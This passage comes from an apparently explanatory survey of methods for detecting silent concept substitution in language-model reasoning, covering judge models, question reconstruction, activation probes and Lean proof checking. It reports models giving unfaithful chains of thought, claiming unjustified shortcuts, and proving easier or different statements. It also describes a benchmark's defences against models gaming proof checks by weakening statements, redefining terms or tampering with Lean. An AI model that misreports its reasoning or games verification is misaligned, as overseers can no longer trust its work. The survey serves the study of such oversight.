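Even a correctly flagged step may not matter, because long chains contain many abandoned attempts. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) combines the judgments of several models. The jury flagged 8,711 steps in 1,920 chains averaging 13,025 tokens, or about 4.5 steps per chain, and rated 3,681 of them "fatal". These are the models' judgments, not confirmed errors.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) traces what happens after a mistaken step in chains from the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. More than 80% of the mistaken steps led to no conclusion, and some of the rest still led to a correct answer. If a model considers averaging the two speeds and then drops the idea, a judge may flag the step even though the answer doesn't depend on it. A useful detector would have to check whether the final answer depends on the substituted concept.

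The judge can also substitute one claim for another. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents a tool that looks up claims from the chain in outside sources. One chain stated, correctly, that any sum of consecutive whole numbers is a difference of two triangular numbers, which are the sums 1, 1 + 2, 1 + 2 + 3 and so on. For example, 4 + 5 + 6 = 15, which is 21 − 6. The tool found a related claim that wasn't equivalent, treated it as a refutation and marked the step as false. It then flagged the steps that depended on that step, so one mismatch led to 18 flagged steps in a row.

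### Rebuilding the question from the answer

The third approach asks which question the reasoning actually answers. It began with Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), who called it "reversing chain of thought" in *RCoT*. One of their examples asks how many stacks of 8 Lana can make from 72 nickels. ChatGPT divided by 5 instead and answered 14. Their method works as follows:

1. **Rebuild the problem.** The model sees only the solution and writes the problem it appears to solve. Here, Lana has 72 nickels and wants piles of 5.
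2. **List the conditions.** The model breaks both problems into separate conditions.
3. **Compare the conditions in both directions.** "Stacks of 8" doesn't follow from the rebuilt problem, so the solution overlooked it. "Piles of 5" doesn't follow from the original, so the solution invented it.
4. **Compare the questions.** The model decides whether both problems ask for the same thing in the end.

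The model then receives a list of the differences and revises its solution, in this case to 9 stacks.

The fourth step checks directly whether the question has changed. In another example, a mailman delivers 4 pieces of junk mail to each house in 81 blocks of 12 houses, and the question is how many pieces he should give *each block*. The answer is 48, but ChatGPT calculated the total for all 81 blocks, 3,888. In the rebuilt problem, the question is how many pieces he should give out in total, so the substitution is visible even though the multiplication is correct.

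To see what the method detects, Xue and colleagues sorted 100 of ChatGPT's wrong answers by hand:

| Error | Found | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked condition | 5 | 6 |
| Misread question | 5 | 8 |
| Invented condition | 16 | 31 |
| Other errors, such as faulty arithmetic | 0 | 55 |

The method found 26 of the 45 errors it was designed to find and no other errors. This is the most direct evidence that any of the three approaches can detect substitution-like errors, but the numbers are small, and the problems were short exercises given to a model from 2023.

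All 100 answers were wrong, so the table can't give a false-alarm rate. Indirect evidence suggests that false alarms occur, at least when the comparison is crude. Comparing the two problems as a whole, without listing their conditions, reduced ChatGPT's accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 79.0% to 74.2% after revision, so the model must have changed some correct answers to wrong ones. With the full method, accuracy rose to 82.0%.

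Crude comparison can also miss real differences. In one problem, Rebecca has eggs, bananas and marbles, and the task is to find how many groups of 3 she can make from her eggs alone. The rebuilt problem grouped all three kinds of item. The two problems seemed equivalent when compared as a whole, but the list of conditions revealed the difference.

### Later versions of the method

Gourabathina and colleagues use reconstruction to decide when a model should decline to answer. Their method, Trace Inversion, rebuilds the question from the reasoning and compares it with the original in three ways: comparing embeddings, prompting the model to judge whether the two questions have the same intent, and using a separate model trained to check whether one text supports another. The majority result determines whether the model should decline.

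Trace Inversion beat the best of five other methods in 33 of the 36 combinations of four models and nine question sets. Its decisions were right 73.2% of the time on average. Decisions based on embeddings alone were right 84.2% of the time on mathematics and knowledge questions, where a model might invent a missing number. That fell to about 60% on questions about bias and misconceptions, where the change can be as subtle as the one in the cab example.

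These figures measure how well the model decides whether to answer. A decision counts as right if the model declines when its answer would have been wrong or answers when it would have been right. Letting an arithmetic mistake through is therefore a failure even if the model worked on the correct question, so the figures don't measure how often the method detects a changed question. The responses were also limited to 1,024 tokens, much shorter than the chains in which drift is a concern.

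Reconstruction can also miss a substitution in a long chain, because long chains often begin by restating the question. A model asked to rebuild the question can copy that restatement, even if the later working answers something else. The rebuilt question then matches the original.

*Cycle-Consistent Search* (2026) makes this kind of copying harder. It trains search agents by rewarding them when a model can rebuild the user's question from their searches. Tags such as "PERSON" replace the names in the agent's queries, so the model has to recover them from the search results. A similar precaution for a chain of thought would be to remove the opening restatement of the question first, although the remaining text might contain too little to rebuild the question.

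### The three methods on the average-speed problem

The example of the car that travels 60 km at 30 km/h and another 60 km at 60 km/h shows how the methods can fail on different chains. One chain might contain the sentence "The average of the two speeds is 45", and another "The car's average speed over the two 60 km legs is (30 + 60) / 2 = 45". A third might contain the correct statement "The harmonic mean of 30 and 60 is 40". The table illustrates the likely results, which were not measured.

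| Method | "Average of the two speeds" | "Average speed", wrongly calculated | Harmonic mean, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the question | Misses the error, as the wording is similar | Misses the error, as the wording is even closer | May raise a false alarm |
| Judge that sees only the reasoning | Accepts it, as 45 is the average of 30 and 60 | Catches it if the judge applies the definition | Accepts it |
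| Judge that also sees the question | Catches it if the judge applies the definition | Catches it if the judge applies the definition | Accepts it if the judge works out why the mean applies |
| Reconstruction | Catches it, as the rebuilt question omits the distances | May miss it, as the rebuilt question matches | May raise a false alarm, as the rebuilt question asks for a harmonic mean |

A judge that sees the question has the best chance of detecting drift, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake as the model it is checking. It might help to ask the judge what quantity each step calculates before asking whether the step is correct. Reconstructing the question from the chain works best when the substitution shows in the chain's wording, and worst when the chain keeps the original phrase and changes only the calculation.

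### Can people detect it by reading?

People can read a model's reasoning, but they are poor at working out how the model uses it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with chains from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on simple word problems. They removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted it as dependent on the removed one.

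Eighty people then answered 50 questions about these dependencies, each time choosing one of four earlier sentences. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither experience with AI nor a scientific background made a significant difference. Taking the most popular answer to each question raised accuracy only to 40%.

One example suggests why the task was so hard. A problem says that James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the chain later states, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice for the source of that statement was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that remark the model went on to something else. A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that gives the distance.

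The experiment therefore measured what prompted the model to write a sentence, not what justified it. A reader can notice a substitution by comparing the final calculation with the question and seeing that the distances are missing, even without knowing which remark led the model to average the speeds. The result is a good reason to doubt readers' explanations of why a chain drifted, but weaker evidence that they can't detect the drift.

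A closer test would ask people to find an error in the reasoning. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) does this with 42 chains that each contain one inserted error. Some are wrong calculations, and others are premises that contradict the problem or an earlier step. Participants locate the error and choose its type from a list: incorrect calculation, incorrect premise, missing step, irrelevant reasoning or "other". The list has no obvious category for a chain that reasons correctly about the wrong question.

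## Can a model's probabilities and internal activity reveal drift?

A model's word probabilities and internal activity can help predict whether its answer will be wrong, but nobody appears to have tested whether they reveal a change of concept. Researchers study these signals because a written chain can leave out what decided the answer. If it leaves out a substitution, neither a careful reader nor a judge model can detect it from the text.

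### Opposite questions, same answer

Most earlier experiments on such omissions planted a hint in the prompt and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead asked ordinary questions, each in both directions.

One pair of questions concerns the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no again, although the correct answer is yes. It reasoned that neither place is south of the other in a meaningful sense because they are on different continents. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to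 the first and 126 times to the second.

A reader could notice that the second chain changes the meaning of "south of". But only someone who has seen both chains can tell that the model used the ordinary meaning when it led to "no" and dropped it when it led to "yes".

The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, asking each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one version than on the other, and if the errors matched a general tendency to answer yes or no to questions of that type.

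| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

Not all of these pairs involve a change of concept. In a typical model, about half the unfaithful pairs differed only in the facts cited, such as two release dates for the same film. Rewording a question may change which facts the model recalls. That can't explain the roughly 18% of unfaithful pairs in which the model cited consistent facts but argued differently.

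Arcuschin and colleagues also examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards.

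The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the model replaced "no solution exists" with "this example fails". In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid. Such shortcuts tend to recur on the same problems. When researchers reran problems with a confirmed shortcut, 65% of the new chains contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. In all three pairs of models tested, the reasoning model took fewer shortcuts than its counterpart.

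### When does the model settle on its answer?

A chain can also give the wrong impression of when the model reached its answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* using the logit lens. This technique converts a model's activations, the numbers computed inside it as it processes text, into word probabilities before the model has finished its calculation.

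The researchers treated a model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 30%. At each step, they compared this with whether the text had already stated the correct answer:

agreement = (steps where both or neither have reached the answer) / (all steps)

Suppose a chain has ten steps. The answer's probability passes 30% at step 3, but the text doesn't give the answer until step 8. The two don't match from step 3 through step 7, so agreement is 5/10, or 50%.

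Agreement averaged 61.9% across nine open models and seven benchmarks. It ranged from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning test to 91.6% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on a knowledge test. In 58.0% of the mismatches the researchers flagged, the probability of the answer barely changed during the step. They interpret this as the model continuing to write after it has settled on an answer.

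Two experiments suggest that much of this text has no effect on the answer. In one, replacing the text left accuracy almost unchanged. In the other, cutting the chain at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step. A concept that changes in such a passage may therefore not harm the answer.

The claim about timing is less secure. If the model had usually settled on an answer early, the probability should often have locked onto that answer well before the text stated it. But 85% of these steps occurred without such a lead, which the researchers define as at least two steps.

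The measure also misses substitution, because it tracks only the correct answer. In the car example, a model that averages the two speeds will get 45 km/h. The probability of "40" stays low and the text never mentions 40, so the measure counts the two as agreeing at every step and gives the faulty chain a perfect score. Pausing the chain and asking for an answer, as in the experiments on overthinking, would at least reveal the 45.

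A model's activations may contain the right answer even when its chain of thought ends with a wrong one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers transferred activations from one run of a model to another and could recover the correct answer from chains that had ended incorrectly.

### The instability signal

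Word probabilities are easier to obtain than activations, since many companies give outside users the most likely next tokens and their probabilities. In February 2026, Chen, Cheng and colleagues combined two quantities calculated from these probabilities in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*.

The first is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is zero when one token is certain and highest when all the candidates are equally likely. With p(x) for the probability of token x and ln for the natural logarithm:

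H = −sum of p(x) × ln p(x)

The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the probabilities have changed since the previous token. Call the old probabilities P, the new ones Q and their average M:

D = ½ × sum of P(x) × ln(P(x) / M(x)) + ½ × sum of Q(x) × ln(Q(x) / M(x))

D is zero if nothing has changed and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.693, if the two sets of candidates have no token in common. The instability at each token is the sum of the two quantities, and the score for the whole chain is the highest value it reaches:

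I = D + H

Suppose only two words are possible, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and both probabilities then change to 0.5. The averages are 0.7 and 0.3, which gives D = 0.102. The entropy of two equally likely words is 0.693, so I = 0.102 + 0.693 = 0.795. The table compares this with two other cases.

| Old probabilities | New probabilities | D | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
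| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.693 | 0.795 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.693 |

In the last row, the model's preference has completely reversed, yet the score is lower than when its probabilities were more evenly split, because high confidence in the new word keeps the entropy low.

### How well does instability predict errors?

Chen and colleagues report the signal's accuracy as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They tested six small models on the GSM8K word problems and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages.

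| Model | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.673 | 0.594 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.687 | 0.662 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.692 | 0.675 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.714 | 0.568 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.643 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.644 | 0.654 |

The signal is better than chance but far too weak for judging individual answers. Nearly all of its predictive power comes from entropy. On 300 GSM8K problems with the smallest Llama model, the combined score had an AUC of 0.657, compared with 0.650 for entropy alone and 0.511 for divergence alone.

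That is a problem for detecting drift, because divergence is the part that measures change. The likely reason is that the candidates change at almost every token. After "average", the likely next word might be "speed", and after "speed" it might be "is", so D is close to its maximum whether or not the reasoning has changed direction.

On ReClor, a test of logical reasoning, the relationship reversed, and correct answers showed *more* instability. But the model answered only about 8 of the 300 questions correctly, so this result is weak evidence.

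High instability can also accompany a correct answer. In 100 chains from the smallest Llama model, accuracy was 46% when instability peaked in the first quarter of the chain and 14% when it peaked in the second half. The late group had only 14 chains, two of them correct, but the pattern also held among peaks within the first 50 tokens (54% for early peaks and 28% for late ones). Chen and colleagues call early instability "corrective" and suggest that an early peak leaves the model time to recover, but a peak's timing doesn't show that the model revised anything.

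The signal can also miss errors, which is a more serious problem for silent substitution. If "the average of the two speeds" seems like the natural continuation, the model may write it with high confidence, and the signal will stay low. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses "stable-but-wrong" errors. They also capped responses at 128 tokens in their main experiments, so their results are weak evidence about chains of thousands of tokens.

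### Probes for errors

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to extract one piece of information from a model's activations. In the simplest kind, h is the list of activations, and the weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples:

probability of error = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training a probe requires access to the model's activations, so outsiders can do it only with open models.

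Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, divided long chains into sections that each contained an intermediate answer, then trained probes to predict whether that answer was correct. Probes worked better on mathematics than on logic, and the best had an AUC above 0.9. For an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH problems, a probe was right 79% of the time at the end of a section and about 65% a tenth of the way through.

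*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure for whole chains, an AUC of 0.95 for predicting wrong final answers. That result is for the best of the five models tested on new problems, and the other four had AUCs between 0.72 and 0.85. After only the first step of the chain, the AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the text of that step.

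Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors but conceal them. Their comparison with a text classifier doesn't establish this, because the classifier only counted words. It couldn't have detected that a problem about distances had become one about times, but a judge model given the question might have.

A probe's error scores may also reflect how hard a problem is instead of whether the reasoning is faulty. The researchers checked this by comparing correct and wrong chains for the same problem. Wrong chains generally got higher error scores in the ordinary models, but not in the one reasoning model they tested, for which they had only 14 suitable problems. When they used the probe to pick the best of 12 attempts at a problem, its picks were right 62% of the time for one model and 70% for another. Picking at random scored 56% and 72%, and taking the most common answer scored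 75% for both. So the probe was much better at predicting which problems a model would fail than at picking out its good solutions.

### Where in the chain is the error?

A probe meant to detect drift should give a different reading when the concept changes. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) took a reading at every token in chains from seven reasoning models. They used patterns in the readings, such as how often they crossed their average, to predict wrong answers. Erratic readings were the most useful sign of mathematical errors.

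However, the method needed only about the first 5% of the chain to make nearly its best predictions. A misreading at the start could explain this, but so could a problem that was too hard. The result doesn't suggest that the method was detecting gradual changes later in the chain.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to identify the faulty step itself. They replaced parts of Llama 3.1 8B with components that are easier to interpret, mapped which of these influenced each step, and trained a classifier on the shape of the map. Its AUC was 0.92 for arithmetic expressions and 0.70 for GSM8K. Ordinary probes scored only about 0.56 on GSM8K steps, so locating an error is much harder than predicting a wrong answer.

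Even the better method would be hard to use in practice. If it were set to catch 95% of the faulty GSM8K steps, it would also flag about 80% of the sound ones.

For one arithmetic error, the map did show something like a concept. The model had multiplied before finishing an addition in brackets, and a component associated with multiplication was unusually active. When the researchers switched that component off, the model did the addition first and got the right answer.

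### Do the detectors work on new tasks?

The detectors transfer fairly well between similar tasks and poorly between different ones. The table compares each detector with one trained on the test task. The results from Zhang and colleagues are for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | AUC | AUC if trained on the tested task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GSM8K | MATH | 0.80 | 0.84 |
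| Zhang and colleagues | MATH | GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Zhang and colleagues | MATH | Logic questions | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Logic questions | MATH | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Arithmetic | GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Zhao and colleagues | True/false expressions | GSM8K | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Zhao and colleagues | GSM8K | Arithmetic | 0.55 | 0.92 |

Zhao and colleagues largely solved the problem by training on all three of their tasks together, so one detector can learn several kinds of error if it has seen examples of each. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that transfer can depend on the direction. Moving their classifier from MATH to GSM8K lowered its AUC by 18.7 points (on a scale of 0 to 100), but the reverse lowered it by only 3.3.

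A probe can also score highly by detecting something irrelevant. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) points out that researchers often take their examples of each type of reasoning from a different benchmark. A probe can then appear to detect deduction when it is only detecting the benchmark's format.

### Following a concept

Some probes track a concept instead of an error. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) tested whether a probe's reading rose and fell with a concept, such as ambition, that appeared in only two places in a 32-sentence story. The test used stories rather than chains of reasoning.

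*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to chains of thought. Its method, Concept Walk, measures how closely the model's activations align with a direction associated with safety at each step. After the researchers inserted a flawed step, the alignment showed a lasting shift in one example and only a brief one in another. They found the safety direction with the model's reasoning mode off, so it may not have the same meaning during reasoning.

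*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) is closer to the car example because it uses probes to detect whether a GSM8K step involves addition, subtraction or multiplication. Such a probe might show that a model is adding two speeds, but it wouldn't show that the question calls for a different calculation.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model will bypass an altered reasoning step or carry the error forward. When the outcomes were balanced, the probes beat always guessing the most common outcome by 13 to 29 percentage points.

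The "reasoning drift vector" in *Tracing the Traces* (2025) is the difference between a model's activations at the start and end of a chain. Those activations also change during a correct solution, so the vector does not measure substitution, despite its name.

### Has anyone labelled concept shifts directly?

These studies label whether an answer or step is correct, whether a concept is present, or what happens after an alteration. None of them labels the point at which one concept replaces another, so their accuracy figures aren't detection rates for silent concept substitution.

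Access to a model's internals may also help less than expected. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of a model's behaviour by changing the prompt and checking what the model did. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, interpretability tools gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone.

A direct test would need chains in which people had marked each change of concept, along with correct reformulations that look just as different from the original. The car problem offers a suitable pair, because (30 + 60) / 2 is wrong for equal distances and right for equal times. A probe that detected only the calculation would give both chains the same score. A probe that told them apart would still need testing on unrelated concepts, since it might only have learned to detect the word "distance" in the question.

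## Does a computer-checked proof rule out substitution?

A computer-checked proof rules out substitution within the argument, but the theorem it proves may still not be the one someone wanted. A proof checker can confirm that the theorem follows from its definitions, which is a much stronger guarantee than a judge model or a probe can give.

### What a proof checker does

A formal proof is one that has been checked all the way down to the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that mathematicians use software for it. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Lean is their most popular choice. The user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean's language, and a core program called the kernel checks every step. Proofs can use a shared library, mathlib, which contains over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems.

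Translating ordinary mathematics into such a language is called formalisation, or autoformalisation when AI does it. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean.

The faulty argument about the car works only if "average speed" changes meaning between the premises. Lean doesn't allow this, because a name keeps its definition throughout a proof. Suppose the definition is:

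averageSpeed = total distance / total time

For the trip with two 60 km legs, Lean would accept a proof that the total distance divided by the total time equals 40 km/h. To use the average of the two speeds instead, a model would first have to prove that the two quantities are equal, and for this trip they aren't.

Lean does not check that a definition matches its name. If the model defined averageSpeed as (30 + 60) / 2, Lean would accept a proof that it equals 45. The substitution would have happened in the definition, before the proof began. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* gives the example of someone who writes a complicated statement and names it "TheRiemannHypothesis" although it states something else.

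Lean can also have bugs. In July 2026, it accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to a missing check in the kernel, which Lean's developers fixed an hour after receiving the report. Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels for rechecking proofs (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). Rechecking with a second kernel can catch a faulty proof, but it doesn't test whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

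### A statement that looks right but is too weak

Goldbach's conjecture implies that every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two primes, p and q. There are two natural ways to write the condition:

p + q = n

(p + q) − n = 0

The conditions p + q = n and p + q − n = 0 are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but not in Lean when p, q and n are natural numbers, because subtraction then stops at zero. Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the second condition when n is 20. They also satisfy it for every larger n, which makes the conjecture trivial to prove when it is stated with that condition.

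Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture around this kind of subtraction. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. In ordinary arithmetic, the pair (3, 3) gave the wrong sum for all 999,998 even numbers tested except 6.

A mistake can also make a statement too strong. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This kind of mistake is easier to discover because nobody will be able to prove the statement, whereas a statement that is too weak may be easier to prove than the intended one.

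### Erdős problem 75

The flaw can also be in the original question. Problem 75 is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give joined points different colours. The problem is to find a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, whose finite parts all contain large sets of points with no lines between them. For every ε > 0, any sufficiently large part with n points must contain such a set with more than n^(1 − ε) points.

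Feng and colleagues print the solution by Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia. It uses a 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson, which provides a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ whose finite parts need very few colours. A part with n points needs at most log₂(log₂ n) + 3. Points of the same colour are never joined, so the most common colour gives a set of the required kind:

size of the set ≥ n / (log₂(log₂ n) + 3)

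For example, a part with 65,536 points needs at most 7 colours, so at least 9,363 of its points share a colour. The number of colours grows so slowly that, for any ε > 0, this same-coloured set is larger than n^(1 − ε) once n is large enough.

The solution is correct, but outside experts pointed out that Erdős had intended a different question. The online database had accurately copied the question from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated it, though he stated it correctly in two other papers.

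The same 1995 paper suggests a stronger version, in which the unjoined points must make up at least a fixed fraction of n. Feng and colleagues include the correction for this version, which requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ points as well as chromatic number ℵ₁. Another Google model had found a graph that achieves a fraction of one quarter, although the researchers had to assume the continuum hypothesis to repair a step. That graph has more than ℵ₁ points, so it answers the question as originally printed but not as corrected.

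The models didn't substitute anything here, since they solved the questions they received. A faithful Lean formalisation would have included the mistake in those questions, so a Lean proof wouldn't have revealed it, and noticing it required knowing what Erdős meant.

### What "checked in Lean" establishes

Xena's post sets out four questions to ask before trusting such a claim, especially when AI wrote the code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, in which a small website applies them to its own proofs, summarises them as follows:

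- Does the formal statement match the one in ordinary language?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
- Does a second kernel agree?

Only the question of whether the statements match concerns substitution. On the site Artificial Wasteland, all 26 Lean files passed checks by six kernels, but 13 statements on the site's pages were stronger than what the files proved.

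An expert can often compare the two statements by reading a few lines of code. This is much harder when mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code that aren't in mathlib. The company Axiom Math wrote a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups that depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions.

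Xena considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable if most mistakes in the definitions would have made the theorem false. The proof is weaker evidence against a mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove, as in the Goldbach example.

The Lean code may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. In one of OpenAI's October manuscripts, the main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is a corollary from the same paper.

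### A correct theorem with a different proof

Even when the theorem matches, the formal proof may not follow the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that the following expression is never negative when x is at least −1:

x³ − x² − x + 1

The faulty proof factorised a polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The researchers asked the model to write *this argument* in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. The theorem was true, so Lean accepted the proof, but Lean didn't check whether it matched the argument the model was supposed to translate.

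Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in OpenAI's paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean code uses five and is therefore weaker. They don't claim the paper is wrong. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but readers who want to rely on the paper's intermediate results still have to check them separately.

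### How FrontierMath Erdős fixes its statements

Writing the formal statement in advance is one way to prevent a model from choosing an easier question. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) does this for 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Models must prove or disprove each one in Lean. The benchmark belongs to the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom runs the Erdős problem database.

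Fifty of the formal statements come from Formal Conjectures, an open library maintained by Google DeepMind. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each for faithfulness. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that these may still contain errors and that the group was seeking further expert review.

When a problem could be read as several different questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest. The choice can determine the answer. In an earlier project, an AI agent worked on Erdős problem 741, part of which concerns the "density" of a set, roughly the share of whole numbers it contains in the long run. The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density remained open.

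The benchmark checks submissions with Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean. It has defences against several kinds of cheating:

| Attempted exploit | Defence |
|---|---|
| Proving a similar but easier theorem | The statement must be identical to the trusted copy |
| Redefining a term to make the statement trivial | Every definition behind the statement must also be identical |
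| Assuming the result | The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Avoiding the kernel's checks | Comparator replays the entire proof through the kernel |
| Tampering with Lean or mathlib | Comparator runs a clean copy in a separate environment |

The defences in the top two rows rule out substitution by the model, but not a mistake in the trusted copy, which would affect every model tested.

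In the standard test, with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures and four other models resolved none. Further attempts brought Astra's total to five. If many of the statements had been accidentally trivial, the models would probably have resolved more of them. But a statement can be wrong and still difficult, as Erdős problem 75 was.

### Is proving equivalence enough?

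If a trusted formal version already exists, software can try to prove that it and a new version imply each other. A method called BEq+ does this, but it has a weakness as a test of meaning.

*Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with "1 + 1 = 2" and Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean can prove both, so it can also prove that each implies the other. The proof of "if 1 + 1 = 2, then Fermat's Last Theorem" proves the theorem and doesn't use the first part. Deriving two versions from each other is therefore a good test of a restatement only if each derivation uses the statement it starts from.

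BEq+ accepted 94% to 96% of unrelated pairs that were logically equivalent in this way. LeanScorer, which relies on a language model's judgement, accepted 42% of small edits that changed the meaning.

Yu and colleagues' method, ACE, accepted none of either group. When comparing statements with conditions, it requires matching conditions and matching conclusions, so it also rejects some harmless changes. For example, it doesn't treat "a < b" and "a + 1 < b + 1" as the same statement, although each follows from the other. When ACE can't settle a comparison, it reports an inconclusive result.

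### Testing a statement without a reference

New mathematics usually has no trusted formal version to compare a translation with. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested how well models translated 227 university textbook statements into Lean, without using trusted formal versions. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two judge models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. On a random sample, the results matched the majority judgment of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases (91.5%).

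| System | Compiled | Accepted | Rejected translations with real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 3 of 29 |

People reviewed the agent's rejected translations. Claude Opus 5.5 and then GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed those in the other rows, so Opus helped review its own. Only GPT-5.2 judged the translations by the two newest models.

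The agent's results show how checking only whether a translation compiles can encourage substitution, since a model can remove an error by changing what the statement means. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 access to Lean's error messages, and no other tools, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203. Among these, the number that passed the faithfulness test rose from 45 to 127, but the number that failed it rose from 9 to 76.

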